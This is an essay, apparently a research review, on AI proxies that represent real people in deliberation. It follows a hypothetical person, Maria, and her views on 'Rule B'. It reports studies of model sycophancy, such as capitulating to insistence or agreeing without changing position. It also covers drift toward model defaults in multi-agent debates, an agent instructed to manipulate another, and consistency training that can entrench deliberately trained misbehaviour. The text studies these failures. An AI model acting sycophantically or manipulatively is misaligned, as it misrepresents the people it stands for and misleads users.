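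The effect of a profile depended on the model's role. When users asked for personal advice, the models challenged them more if they knew something about them. The reply written with a profile was the more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, when the user said "I strongly disagree", the reply with a profile was the more open to the user's side in 73% of comparisons. A proxy discussing a rule is much more like a debater than an adviser. In one model that Kelley and Riedl examined further, age, education and similar facts were enough to produce the effect, while irrelevant neutral text did not produce it.

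They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. The defender became more likely to switch sides as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent did not significantly change how often it switched. When the opponent built its rebuttals out of personal experience, the estimated odds of a switch were about 2.4 times as high as with generic rebuttals.

This last result may not be sycophancy. "My father's doctors told him nothing, and my sister found out too late that she had the same disease" is a personal story, but it also contains the argument about relatives, which could give Maria a reason to drop Rule B. To find out whether the argument or the emotional appeal has the effect, an organiser would have to compare the story with the same argument without personal detail, and with an equally moving story that is irrelevant to the rule.

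None of the four studies tested proxies of real people. Peng and colleagues did build such proxies, called twins, and their results bear on the other half of the problem, whether a proxy changes its position when it has a reason to. In one experiment, people and their twins rated jobs at firms that used either algorithms or human staff to screen applicants. Learning that a firm used algorithms lowered people's ratings of how sociable the workplace would be more than six times as much as it lowered their twins' ratings. The twins' answers also shifted too little on four of the other seven questions. In another experiment, with 1,001 twins, the twins' answers shifted less than people's when both were asked to consider the other side, though the result may depend on the wording.

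Nobody in those experiments argued with the twins, so they may give in easily under pressure. But together the studies raise the possibility that a proxy responds too much to insistence and too little to facts. A test with only one kind of challenge wouldn't detect that.

### When the person would give way too

Maria may hate arguments. If she would drop her support for Rule B after a couple of objections, a faithful proxy should drop it too. The 25 points of capitulation in the invented test could therefore accurately reflect how Maria would respond or result from the model's training, and we can't tell which from the proxy's answers alone.

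Removing Maria from the prompt is the easiest first check. If the model gives way equally often with no profile, or with the profile of somebody known to be stubborn, its yielding says nothing about her. The more informative check uses the same three messages on a number of real people and on their proxies. Let y_i be the percentage points by which a bare challenge changes person i's answers, after subtracting the neutral rate, and z_i the same figure for her proxy. Then fit

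z_i = a + b × y_i

If the proxies' pliability comes from the people they represent, a will be near 0 and b near 1. If it comes from the model, b will be near 0 and a will be the model's own rate. Suppose Maria scores 30 and her neighbour 5, while their proxies score 25 and 24. Then b is only 0.04 and a is 23.8, so Maria's proxy resembles her because she happens to be about as pliable as the model. Her proxy would look quite faithful if we considered it alone.

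This requires data that proxy builders don't usually have. The questionnaires behind the twins of Peng and colleagues include 279 questions from 19 personality tests, plus questions on reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics, but the list contains no measure of how a person answers after somebody disagrees with her. An agreeableness score is a poor substitute, because the model could apply its stereotype of agreeable people, as the characters in the study by Shah and colleagues did, and the score wouldn't show whether Maria fits that stereotype.

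Measuring y for Maria directly takes many questions. If she changes 10% of her answers when asked neutrally and 40% when challenged, estimating the difference with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 33 questions of each kind. She would surely notice what was going on long before the end. Asking many people a few questions each is more practical, but it makes the individual scores noisy, and noise in y pulls b towards 0 even if the proxies are perfect. If only 40% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between people, faithful proxies would show a slope of about 0.4, so the analyst has to estimate that share and correct for it.

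A single score for pliability would also leave out much of what makes a person pliable. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human ingratiation, which nearly always takes place within a hierarchy or social role and depends on someone's personality, knowledge and position, with a model's sycophancy, which comes from its training and design. Maria might defer to a doctor but not to a neighbour, or give way about restaurants but never about her mother's care. The data should therefore record who challenged her and on what subject. If her proxy gives way to everybody on everything at about the same rate, its pliability probably comes from the model rather than from her.

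In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the type of agreement just 58% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three types perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. Different prompts would produce different internal activity anyway, but the separation was still 97% accurate when the situation alone produced the pressure. An organiser with access to the model's internals could perhaps use this to detect that Maria's proxy is giving way as someone who avoids conflict would. That wouldn't show that Maria herself avoids conflict, so the organiser would still need to compare the proxy's behaviour with hers.

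Suppose the organiser has all these data, and Maria really would give way. A forecast should include her giving way, just as it should include framing effects. It is less clear that her "reject" should count in a hypothetical agreement, since she has heard no reason against Rule B. If she gave way only to end an unpleasant conversation, her standpoint hasn't changed.

But insistence sometimes gives a person a reason to change her position. Maria may care only a little about Rule B and be content to let someone who cares a great deal have his way, or she may take his persistence as a sign that he knows something she doesn't. Pulipaka and colleagues say that distress alone shouldn't change an assistant's position, which seems right when the question is whether a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. But when people are deciding which rules they can live under together, Maria should arguably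 consider another person's distress at a rule.

Her answer in the conversation doesn't show which of these happened, but a later one might. If somebody asks her in private the next day and she accepts Rule B again, she was probably keeping the peace. If she still rejects it and can explain why the other person's objection mattered to her, she has revised her view. The most useful record for building and checking a proxy would contain both the answer she gave under pressure and the one she gave later in private.

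## Discussion among several proxies

Proxies might discuss a proposal before they vote on it. Suppose Maria's proxy accepts Rule B at first, debates it with five others, and then rejects it. The change could be justified if another proxy pointed out that relatives may need to get tested. But her proxy may instead have drifted towards the model's default, or followed something it wrote a few turns earlier. The transcript can look the same in every case, so an organiser has to run comparisons to find out what changed the proxy's position.

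### Drift towards the model default

The best-known early evidence of such a slide comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* by Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024). They had a language model write life stories for 40 invented Republicans and 40 invented Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent from each party then debated one of these issues with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", to measure the model's default position. All three rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round, and these ratings were not included in the conversation.

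The default agent held its position while the partisans moved towards it. The default agent was close to the Democrat's view on every issue except immigration, so the Republican moved the most. Most of the movement came in the first round. The partisans still moved towards the default agent's position when it was absent, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other, so arguments from the other side can't be the whole cause. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, where Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after talking to people from their own side.

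They then changed the default. They asked a Republican agent 100 political questions, 20 times each, and trained a small model on the 2,000 answers. When they reran the debates on this model with the original life stories, even the Democratic agents moved toward Republican views.

This is good evidence that the underlying model influences agents' final positions. But it doesn't show how much of the movement depended on debate, because no agent spoke without hearing the others. Later studies added that comparison, which changed the conclusions considerably.

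### How much changes without a discussion

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. When answering alone, 37% changed their answer. Of those that didn't, 29% adopted another copy's answer after seeing only the answers, and a further 15% did so only after seeing the reasoning as well.

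The 37% figure varies by model, and was 12% and 74% in two others. In a separate test with GPT-4o, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 17%. These questions also have right answers, so when four copies disagree with a fifth, their disagreement is some evidence against its answer even if they give no reasons. It is less clear that five other people's votes alone would give Maria a reason to reject Rule B.

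### Six agents in a room

The fullest test on questions without right answers is in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), from KAIST and Seoul National University. The researchers used 640 profiles of invented Koreans, each with a short life story, and eight policy questions from national surveys, each reduced to two positions. They ran the central comparisons on six models and some further tests on fewer, with GPT-6 Sol as the main model throughout.

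Each room had six agents, three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole transcript and spoke once, in random order. Before the debate and after each round, each agent chose a position in a private survey, and these answers were not added to the transcript. On one question, too few profiles took the minority side to fill a balanced room, which left seven questions.

Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The transcripts looked like real deliberation. In GPT-6 Sol's debates, as scored by two judge models, the share of turns answering a specific earlier point rose from 70% to 94%, and the average number of distinct reasons per agent rose from 2.3 in its first turn to 4.1 by the end.

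Jang and colleagues then removed the discussion. In the re-ask condition, agents answered the survey three more times. This changed 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, and between 5% and 30% across the six models, even at temperature 0. The changes largely cancelled out, so the rooms stayed close to three against three. In the sealed monologue, each agent spoke three times as before but saw only its own earlier turns. The rooms reached nearly the same result as they had after a debate.

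The table gives the percentage choosing the first position in each pair. The last four columns are for GPT-6 Sol.

| Question | Real Koreans | No profile | All 640 profiles | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment, or grow the economy | 68 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Penalise polluters, or rely on voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Adapt to climate change, or switch energy sources | 70 | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
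| Develop renewables, or recycling | 51 | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| Expand childcare, or improve the curriculum | 58 | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Support families by tax cuts, or by cash | 56 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease housing loans, or reserve homes for young families | 53 | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debates and 39% to 44% in monologues. In five of the models, the average difference between a debate and a monologue was less than half an agent per room. For Qwen 3.8 Flash, it may have been slightly larger.

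Room averages can hide individual changes that cancel out, so Jang and colleagues also ran the monologues twice. For GPT-6 Sol, an agent's final answer differed between debate and monologue 4.6 percentage points more often than it differed between two monologues, so hearing the others changed the answer of roughly one agent in 20. The effect was largest on the question about polluters, which split the profiles most evenly. Rule B is also an evenly split question for Maria's proxy, so other speakers might matter more there than the overall figure suggests.

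The same comparison would work for her proxy. Suppose it accepts Rule B in 60% of fresh renderings, 45% after three turns of monologue and 42% after a debate. Writing about the rule then accounts for 15 points of the fall, and exposure to other proxies for only 3. The organiser would need about 2,200 monologue runs and 2,200 debate runs for that 3-point difference to be twice its standard error.

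The table also complicates the earlier account of drift. On climate strategy, GPT-6 Sol almost never chose adaptation without a profile, yet nearly every agent favoured it by the end of the debates. On climate technology, the model always chose renewables without a profile, yet three-quarters of the agents ended up opposing them. Both results were close to the answer the model gives for most Korean profiles, rather than its default answer without a profile. An organiser who looked for drift by comparing the results with that default would have missed it on these two questions.

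On six of the seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's rooms ended in about the same place whether they started balanced or unanimous on either side. This can produce agreement that the public doesn't have. On housing, where real Koreans split 53 to 47, six people picked at random would all give the same answer only about 3% of the time before any discussion. The simulated rooms ended with an average of 5.7 of six agents supporting easier loans, so at least 70% of the rooms must have ended unanimous.

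### What the agent has already written

The prompts probably explain why an agent abandons its position when nobody has argued with it. Its survey answer never appears in its later instructions, so it composes a view from scratch when it speaks. That view then stays in its context and affects the answers that follow. Some agents may also have been easy to shift, because on the lopsided questions half the seats went to the few profiles that had given an unusual answer. But the rooms were still balanced when the agents were asked again, so unstable answers alone don't explain the movement, and having to write a speech evidently contributed.

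Jang and colleagues tested this by adding a line that named the agent's chosen side to the first speaking prompt. The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6 Sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. An opening speech in favour of the agent's side worked about as well as the added line.

Agents seem to keep their positions because they can see their own earlier turns. When the researchers left the debates unchanged but hid an agent's own turns from it during the survey, movement returned, to 14% for GPT-6 Sol and between 32% and 65% for the others. In a separate run with GPT-6 Sol on three questions, agents that had opened with a speech for their side never left that side, even when an ally's turns were hidden. When their own turns were hidden, 47% moved to the other side.

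A debate transcript therefore doesn't reveal whether anyone has changed their mind for a reason. Among GPT-6 Sol's debates, rooms in which no agent moved scored at least as well as ordinary rooms on respect, justification and responsiveness. The monologues also scored at least as well as the debates on justification and respect. (These scores are rough, since two human annotators agreed only weakly on most of them.)

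### Agents built from real people

Jang and colleagues also built agents from real people's survey records, whereas the profiles so far described no particular person. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers polled them before they had any information, after they had studied the issue, and after a three-day meeting. For each model, the researchers created 498 agents from individual records of the first poll, matched to the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

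Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57% at first, 59% after study and 59% after the meeting. Support among the agents started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model. After the debates it was between 31% and 49%, so all six models produced a majority for halting construction. Monologues had a similar result, with support between 28% and 49%. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming.

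Each profile held only five attributes (age, sex, province, occupation and party), far less than Maria's proxy would have. The simulated debate was also much more limited than three days with experts and moderators. Because the organisers published only totals for the later polls, nobody can check whether an agent changed its mind when its real counterpart did. The result is a reason for caution about thin profiles, but it doesn't show how a proxy with a two-hour interview would behave.

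In one version, each agent received the real person's first answer as its own position. This answer contradicted what 30% to 49% of the agents had chosen after reading the summaries. Of these agents, 88% to 100% finished on the side they had been given. This brought the totals closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents followed their instructions.

Two other studies compare proxies directly with the people they represent. *DEBATE* (2025) covers 2,788 people who discussed issues in 697 groups. When proxies of the same people held the discussions, they converged more than the human groups had, although further training reduced the difference. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each participant with an agent that had the same profile and saw the same three messages from peers. The people's opinions hardly shifted overall, apart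 from a slight move towards the middle, and the agents struggled to reproduce their changes.

A test of Maria's proxy would need this pairing, because the Korean controls can only show that the other speakers had some effect.

### The same argument under four names

A further experiment with the Shin-Kori agents varied only the supposed source of an argument. After reading the summaries, each agent saw one statement against its position. The statement was either unlabelled or attributed to the agent's own last turn, an expert or another participant. The table gives the percentage of agents that took the side the statement argued for.

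| Model | Own last turn | No label | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | 74 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

An argument from another participant was the least persuasive in five of the six models. For GPT-6 Sol, 18% of answers changed after such an argument, hardly more than the 16% that changed on the policy questions when the agents heard no argument. If Maria's proxy works like this, the point about relatives might have little effect when her neighbour's proxy makes it, but a large effect when the same words appear under her own proxy's name.

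That wouldn't necessarily mean her proxy had found the argument convincing. It might have been keeping its answers consistent, or might have read the label as an instruction about which side to take. Jang and colleagues leave the cause open. They also didn't test a label without an argument, so their figures can't separate the effect of supposedly having taken a side from the effect of the reasons given for it. The result does fit Armstrong's finding that a single inserted answer can change a model's later ones.

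Psychologists have played a similar trick on people. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), 160 visitors to a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted" in a statement about government surveillance of email. The researchers asked people to read these answers aloud and explain them.

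People corrected only 44% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 50% when they concerned current issues. Overall, 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had just said. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People were more likely to notice reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of those at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

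In a later experiment during a Swedish election campaign, people detected no more than 22% of the changes to their political answers (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). So people can accept a false record of their own views almost as readily as the agents did. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that this happens because people infer their reasons from their own survey answers.

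However, the people could have remembered their real answers, and many did, whereas the Shin-Kori agents' earlier choices weren't in the prompt. The false turn was the only record of what the agents had said, so they didn't overlook anything by accepting it.

People also seem to keep some trace of their original answer even when they miss the change. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure in Argentina. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the alteration. Unlike in Sweden, the false answers didn't change how people intended to vote. This suggests that a person's view is more than the latest record of it. Whether the same is true of a proxy presumably depends on how much its interview covers the question.

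A fairer comparison would leave the proxy's real answer in the conversation and then misreport it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) has a suitable design. In one condition, the next message calmly thanks the model for choosing the option it rejected. In another, the message reports the choice correctly but urges the model to reconsider. A control condition does neither. If Maria's proxy accepted Rule B and then agreed when told "so you reject it", the organiser could compare these conditions to tell whether the false report or the pressure was responsible.

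### When proxies run on different models

All six agents in a Korean room ran on the same model. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, varied whether agents shared a model in 480 debates about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. Each debate had two agents and lasted 20 rounds. One agent, the opponent, received a position to argue (human causes, natural causes or neutral), and the other, the discussant, received none. Both repeatedly rated their view from 0 to 6, where 6 meant firm belief in human causes. The table gives the average gap between the two agents' ratings.

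| Discussant | Opponent | Gap before | Gap after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | 1.47 | 0.21 | −1.26 (−1.52 to −0.99) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.85 | 1.60 | −0.25 (−0.69 to 0.19) |
| GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.20 | 3.03 | +0.83 (0.36 to 1.31) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-6 Luna | 1.63 | 2.33 | +0.70 (0.16 to 1.24) |

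On average, agents running on the same model moved closer together and agents running on different models moved apart, but among the same-model pairs only the result for GPT-6 Luna is clear. In the GPT-6 Luna debates, the opponent, whose job was to persuade, shifted 1.23 points towards human causes, which mostly returned it to the model's default. The discussant, which had started at about 5.9, barely moved. An extra instruction to manipulate the other agent made no reliable difference.

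The pattern may not hold for moral rules, since the experiment used only two models and one topic on which scientists agree. None of the agents represented a person, either. But the result still suggests a problem for reaching agreement through proxies. Six proxies might converge on Rule B if they all ran on one model, but not if they were split between two, and Maria has no reason to care which company's model runs her neighbour's proxy.

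Choosing who talks to whom could have a similar effect. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed agents in networks and found that opinions converged more easily when agents often met others from the opposing group, while separate opinions could survive when agents mostly met their own side. The effect was stronger in some models than in others.

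### Agreeing without changing position

The agents in the climate debates also had to accept, reject or ignore each argument they heard. They accepted about nine in ten, yet the average gap between their ratings across all 480 debates stayed the same. The position an agent reports evidently does not always reflect what it says about an argument.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys. Each turn came with a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to test the other position, or no instruction about tone. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly turns and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A judge model that wasn't shown the instructions mostly classified the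 replies the same way. But 92% to 97% of the models' final answers matched their initial ones.

In another test, Qian secretly told one model to oppose whatever message it had just received. The model it opposed changed its answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

These models moved far less than the Korean agents, possibly for two reasons. They had no profiles, so they began at their own default answers rather than at an assigned position they could drift away from. They also wrote down their answers and reasons before the debate, and these stayed in the prompt, much like the restated positions in the Korean rooms. One measurement supports the second reason. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it eventually chose an average probability of 46% before it had stated an answer, and 93% once its answer was in the conversation. Maria's proxy, at 60% on Rule B, might likewise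 become more fixed in its answer after its first turn, whichever side it took.

Models sometimes made genuine concessions. When a model strongly agreed with an objection to its own position, it switched its answer in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the mix of models, though each mix had at most 20 such cases. In one such case, the other speaker had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first model hadn't considered. Qian suggests that this is rare because all the models work from the same prompt and knowledge, and that debate might achieve more if the participants had different information.

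Proxies of real people have different information, at least in principle. Maria's interview describes her mother's illness, while her neighbour's might describe a hereditary disease in the family. An organiser could run the discussion of Rule B twice, once with the passage about the disease in the neighbour's interview and once without it. If Maria's proxy changes its position only when the passage is included, and a monologue changes its position no more than simply asking again does, then the neighbour's information probably influenced it.

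## Methods for making a proxy's answers steadier

If Maria's proxy gives inconsistent answers about Rule B, an organiser can average over more renderings, change the text in the prompt, retrain the model, or exclude answers that vary. Each of these makes the record look steadier, but only some make it more accurate. A proxy might always accept Rule B because its prompt contains "you accept Rule B", or because the interview shows how Maria thinks about unwelcome news. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, but only in the second does the stability come from evidence about her.

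### Averaging over wordings and orders

Averaging leaves the proxy as it is and improves the estimate of what it tends to answer. It reduces the effects of the random draw, the wording and the order of options, and for a fixed number of calls it works best with many wordings and few repeats. It can't remove a lean that the model has under every wording. If the proxy's average acceptance rate is m and Maria's own is π, the expected squared error is

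(m − π)² + (standard error)²

and averaging shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example, going from one wording to 20 cut the standard error from 16 points to 6. If Maria is torn and would accept Rule B 60% of the time, the typical error falls by the same amount. If she would always accept it, the typical error only falls from 43 points to 40.

Comparisons with real people also suggest a small gain from lowering the temperature. Peng and colleagues ran their twins at a temperature of 0.7 and then at 0, which removes most of the randomness in sampling. The average correlation between twins and people rose from 0.197 to 0.232, the best result of any setup they tried.

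### Restating the person's position

An organiser can write Maria's position into the prompt and repeat it during the conversation. This mainly reduces drift and capitulation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a comparison of such reminders, cites work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. This may happen because the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows.

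Restating an agent's position in the prompt is very effective at keeping that position from changing, as the Korean debates showed, but it works for whatever position the prompt contains. In one version, Jang and colleagues assigned sides to match the population's opinions instead of using the agents' own survey answers, and restating the assigned side still sharply reduced movement. A proxy's steadiness under this method therefore shows that the model follows its prompt, but is not evidence of what the person thinks about questions they never answered.

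Common measures of drift have the same limitation. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long conversations between simulated characters, puts fixed questions to a character before each turn, outside the conversation, and measures how far the answers have moved from the first ones. It defines the character by its prompt, so a model that keeps following the prompt will score just as well if the prompt misdescribes Maria.

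A defender of restating can argue that a recorded answer is the best evidence available, which is hard to dispute for a question Maria has already answered. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, people matched their own earlier answers more often than even the best proxies did. Copying Maria's old answer should therefore be more accurate than asking her proxy to work out a new one, and there should be a good reason for any proxy answer that contradicts the record.

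The reply fails when the record doesn't contain the answer. Maria told her interviewer that doctors should respect a patient's wish not to know. Turning this into "you accept Rule B" requires an inference about AI assistants, which the proxy will then repeat as if Maria had stated it. All the uncertainty was in that inference, and the proxy's steady answers no longer show it.

Telling the proxy to keep to Maria's old answer also fails when the agreement concerns what she would accept after hearing new reasons. The old answer is evidence of where she would start, but the instruction prevents the proxy from revising it. An organiser could instead record what Maria was asked, when she answered and what reasons she gave. The proxy could then reason from this record, though it may still treat it as an order.

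Two checks help to show where the steadiness comes from. One is to reverse the line in the prompt that states Maria's position. If the proxy defends "you reject Rule B" as firmly as it defended the opposite, its steadiness comes from that line. The other is to take the line out and delete the passages about Maria's mother and her doctors. If the proxy's acceptance rate doesn't change, those passages weren't supporting its answer. Neither check shows that the answer is Maria's. That requires comparing the proxy's answers with hers on questions that the organiser kept out of the prompt.

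### Richer profiles

A richer profile should help with every source of variation, because a model with relevant facts has to guess less. The amount of text matters less than one might expect. In Peng's study, a summary of about 13,000 characters did about as well as the full profiles of about 128,000 characters.

The full twins' answers were also still close to the model's default. On a 0-to-1 scale, they differed by an average of 0.175 from those of a model with no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own. Some of this is expected, because people's answers contain noise that no prediction can match. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

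A more detailed profile can make a large difference on some questions. When people rated how little control they felt they had, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555. Peng and colleagues chose this example for its sharp contrast, so it isn't typical. The personality questions in the profiles presumably relate much more directly to feelings of control than to a rule for AI assistants.

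*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* therefore selects evidence instead of adding more. For each new question, its software identifies the attitudes and abilities the answer might depend on and searches the person's earlier answers for evidence of them. For Rule B, it might select what Maria said about her mother and leave out her shopping habits. This makes it easier to see what evidence an answer is based on, but the software can only use evidence that has already been collected.

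### Interviews on the topic

The obvious remedy for missing evidence is to interview Maria about the rule. On Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, some agents interviewed the people they represented and others didn't, so the two groups can be compared. By then the platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It periodically looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without consulting the user. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews the user on that topic. Some users run their own agents elsewhere and connect them to the platform.

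Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using cosine similarity, a score that rises as two texts become more alike.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an externally hosted agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a memory the study counts as substantial, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The externally hosted agents presumably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so one model's tendencies probably don't fully explain the similarity.

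Agents with longer memories had opinions that were slightly more similar to others' (a correlation of +0.15). Low and colleagues note that users with long profiles may be a narrower group to begin with.

They also caution that diversity is an imperfect sign that agents represent their users faithfully. Users who agree should get similar opinions, and an agent that made up views at random would score well on diversity. Cosine similarity also responds to phrasing, so an interview might make the texts less similar simply by supplying each user's own words. The result is suggestive at best, because it rests on only 33 opinions from users who chose to be interviewed. It also doesn't measure steadiness, because nobody asked the same agent for the same opinion twice.

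A better test is to ask users whether the opinions are right. Habermolt emails each user weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them, and lets them edit or withdraw anything the agent wrote. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. This could mean the opinions were good or few people checked, but Low and colleagues treat it as a failure of the correction process. Some of the few who complained softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents' instructions may have contributed to the strong claims, since they forbid hedging and require a clear claim in the first sentence, which makes opinions look firmer regardless of how firm the user is.

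The platform then combines the opinions by having agents propose and rank shared statements. It picks a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. Low and colleagues compared the winners in ten deliberations with statements that a model wrote in a single call. In comparisons with a clear verdict, the platform's statement represented the agent better 62% of the time according to one judge model and 93% according to another. The judges relied on each agent's profile and opinion, without input from the user, so an error in the profile would also affect their verdicts.

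Topic interviews are still the most promising of these methods for Rule B because they add evidence on the question itself. However, they take up Maria's time, which the proxy was supposed to save.

### Training for persona consistency

Retraining changes the model instead of the prompt. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a student, a patient in therapy or a chat partner. They wanted to stop failures such as a depressed patient who becomes cheerful after one kind remark. A larger model judged the conversations on three measures:

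- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the character's lines that fit its description.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict nothing the character said earlier.
- Q&A consistency is the share of questions about the character that get the same answer from the conversation as from the description.

The training rewarded the first measure and raised it by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The untrained model scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66, so these gains bring the scores to about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. The scores stayed high in longer conversations.

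These are large gains, but the characters were synthetic, so nobody could check them against a real person. The measures would also fail to detect much of Maria's problem. Her interview doesn't mention Rule B, so "accept" and "reject" could both fit her description and earn the same reward. Line-to-line consistency would reward the proxy for keeping its first answer, whichever it was. A proxy that accepts in 60% of first answers could then defend acceptance throughout 60% of its conversations and rejection throughout the other 40%. Each conversation would be consistent, but the proxy's stance would still depend on which answer it happened to sample first.

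Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind, and they warn against assuming that a consistent character is a faithful one. For example, a simulated therapy patient who never improves is consistent, even though therapy is supposed to change people.

Training on real behaviour is more likely to bring the proxy closer to the person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites cases where it improved predictions, including Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. But Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as a basis for Peng's twins, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the twins' survey data did not beat the ordinary model at temperature 0.

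*Point of Order* (2025) trained models to simulate participants in civic deliberation and measured how easily their turns could be attributed to the right speaker. Training reduced the average change between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. It helped in 12 of 18 comparisons, but if training had no effect, a result at least that good would still occur by chance 12% of the time.

### Training against sycophancy

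Consistency training targets capitulation more directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt repeats it with a cue the model should ignore, such as the user's stated preference for a wrong answer. The model answers the clean prompt, then learns to respond to the wrapped prompt in the same way. One version trains it to produce the same text, and another trains it to have similar internal activity while reading the text the two prompts share.

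The table gives the percentage of exam questions on which a model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

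Accuracy on the unmodified questions changed by at most 2.5 points. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the most resistant.

For Maria's proxy, the clean prompt would be Rule B alone, and the wrapped one would add "I'd reject it myself". Successful training would bring the proxy back to its 60% acceptance rate when somebody disagrees, but it wouldn't show whether 60% is right. The organiser would also have to keep real arguments, such as the point about relatives, out of the wrapped prompts, or the model would learn to ignore them along with the pressure. Irpan and colleagues raise a similar concern, that models may learn to ignore too much.

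They also warn that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, including some trained to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Only 25% of 174 training runs made the sycophantic models less sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 models without the usual assistant training, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points, while in the versions with that training it hardly changed (−0.2 points).

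The two results are compatible. Irpan's models mostly answered well when nobody pushed them, so making them consistent spread a good answer. Many of Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, so making them consistent spread a bad one. Training could entrench a model's default answer in the same way. Suppose Maria would reject Rule B, but a developer trains her proxy on the majority answer from 25 renderings, which is "accept" 85% of the time. A proxy that learned this rate exactly would accept almost always after another round of training, so its answers would be much steadier but wrong more often.

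### Letting the proxy abstain

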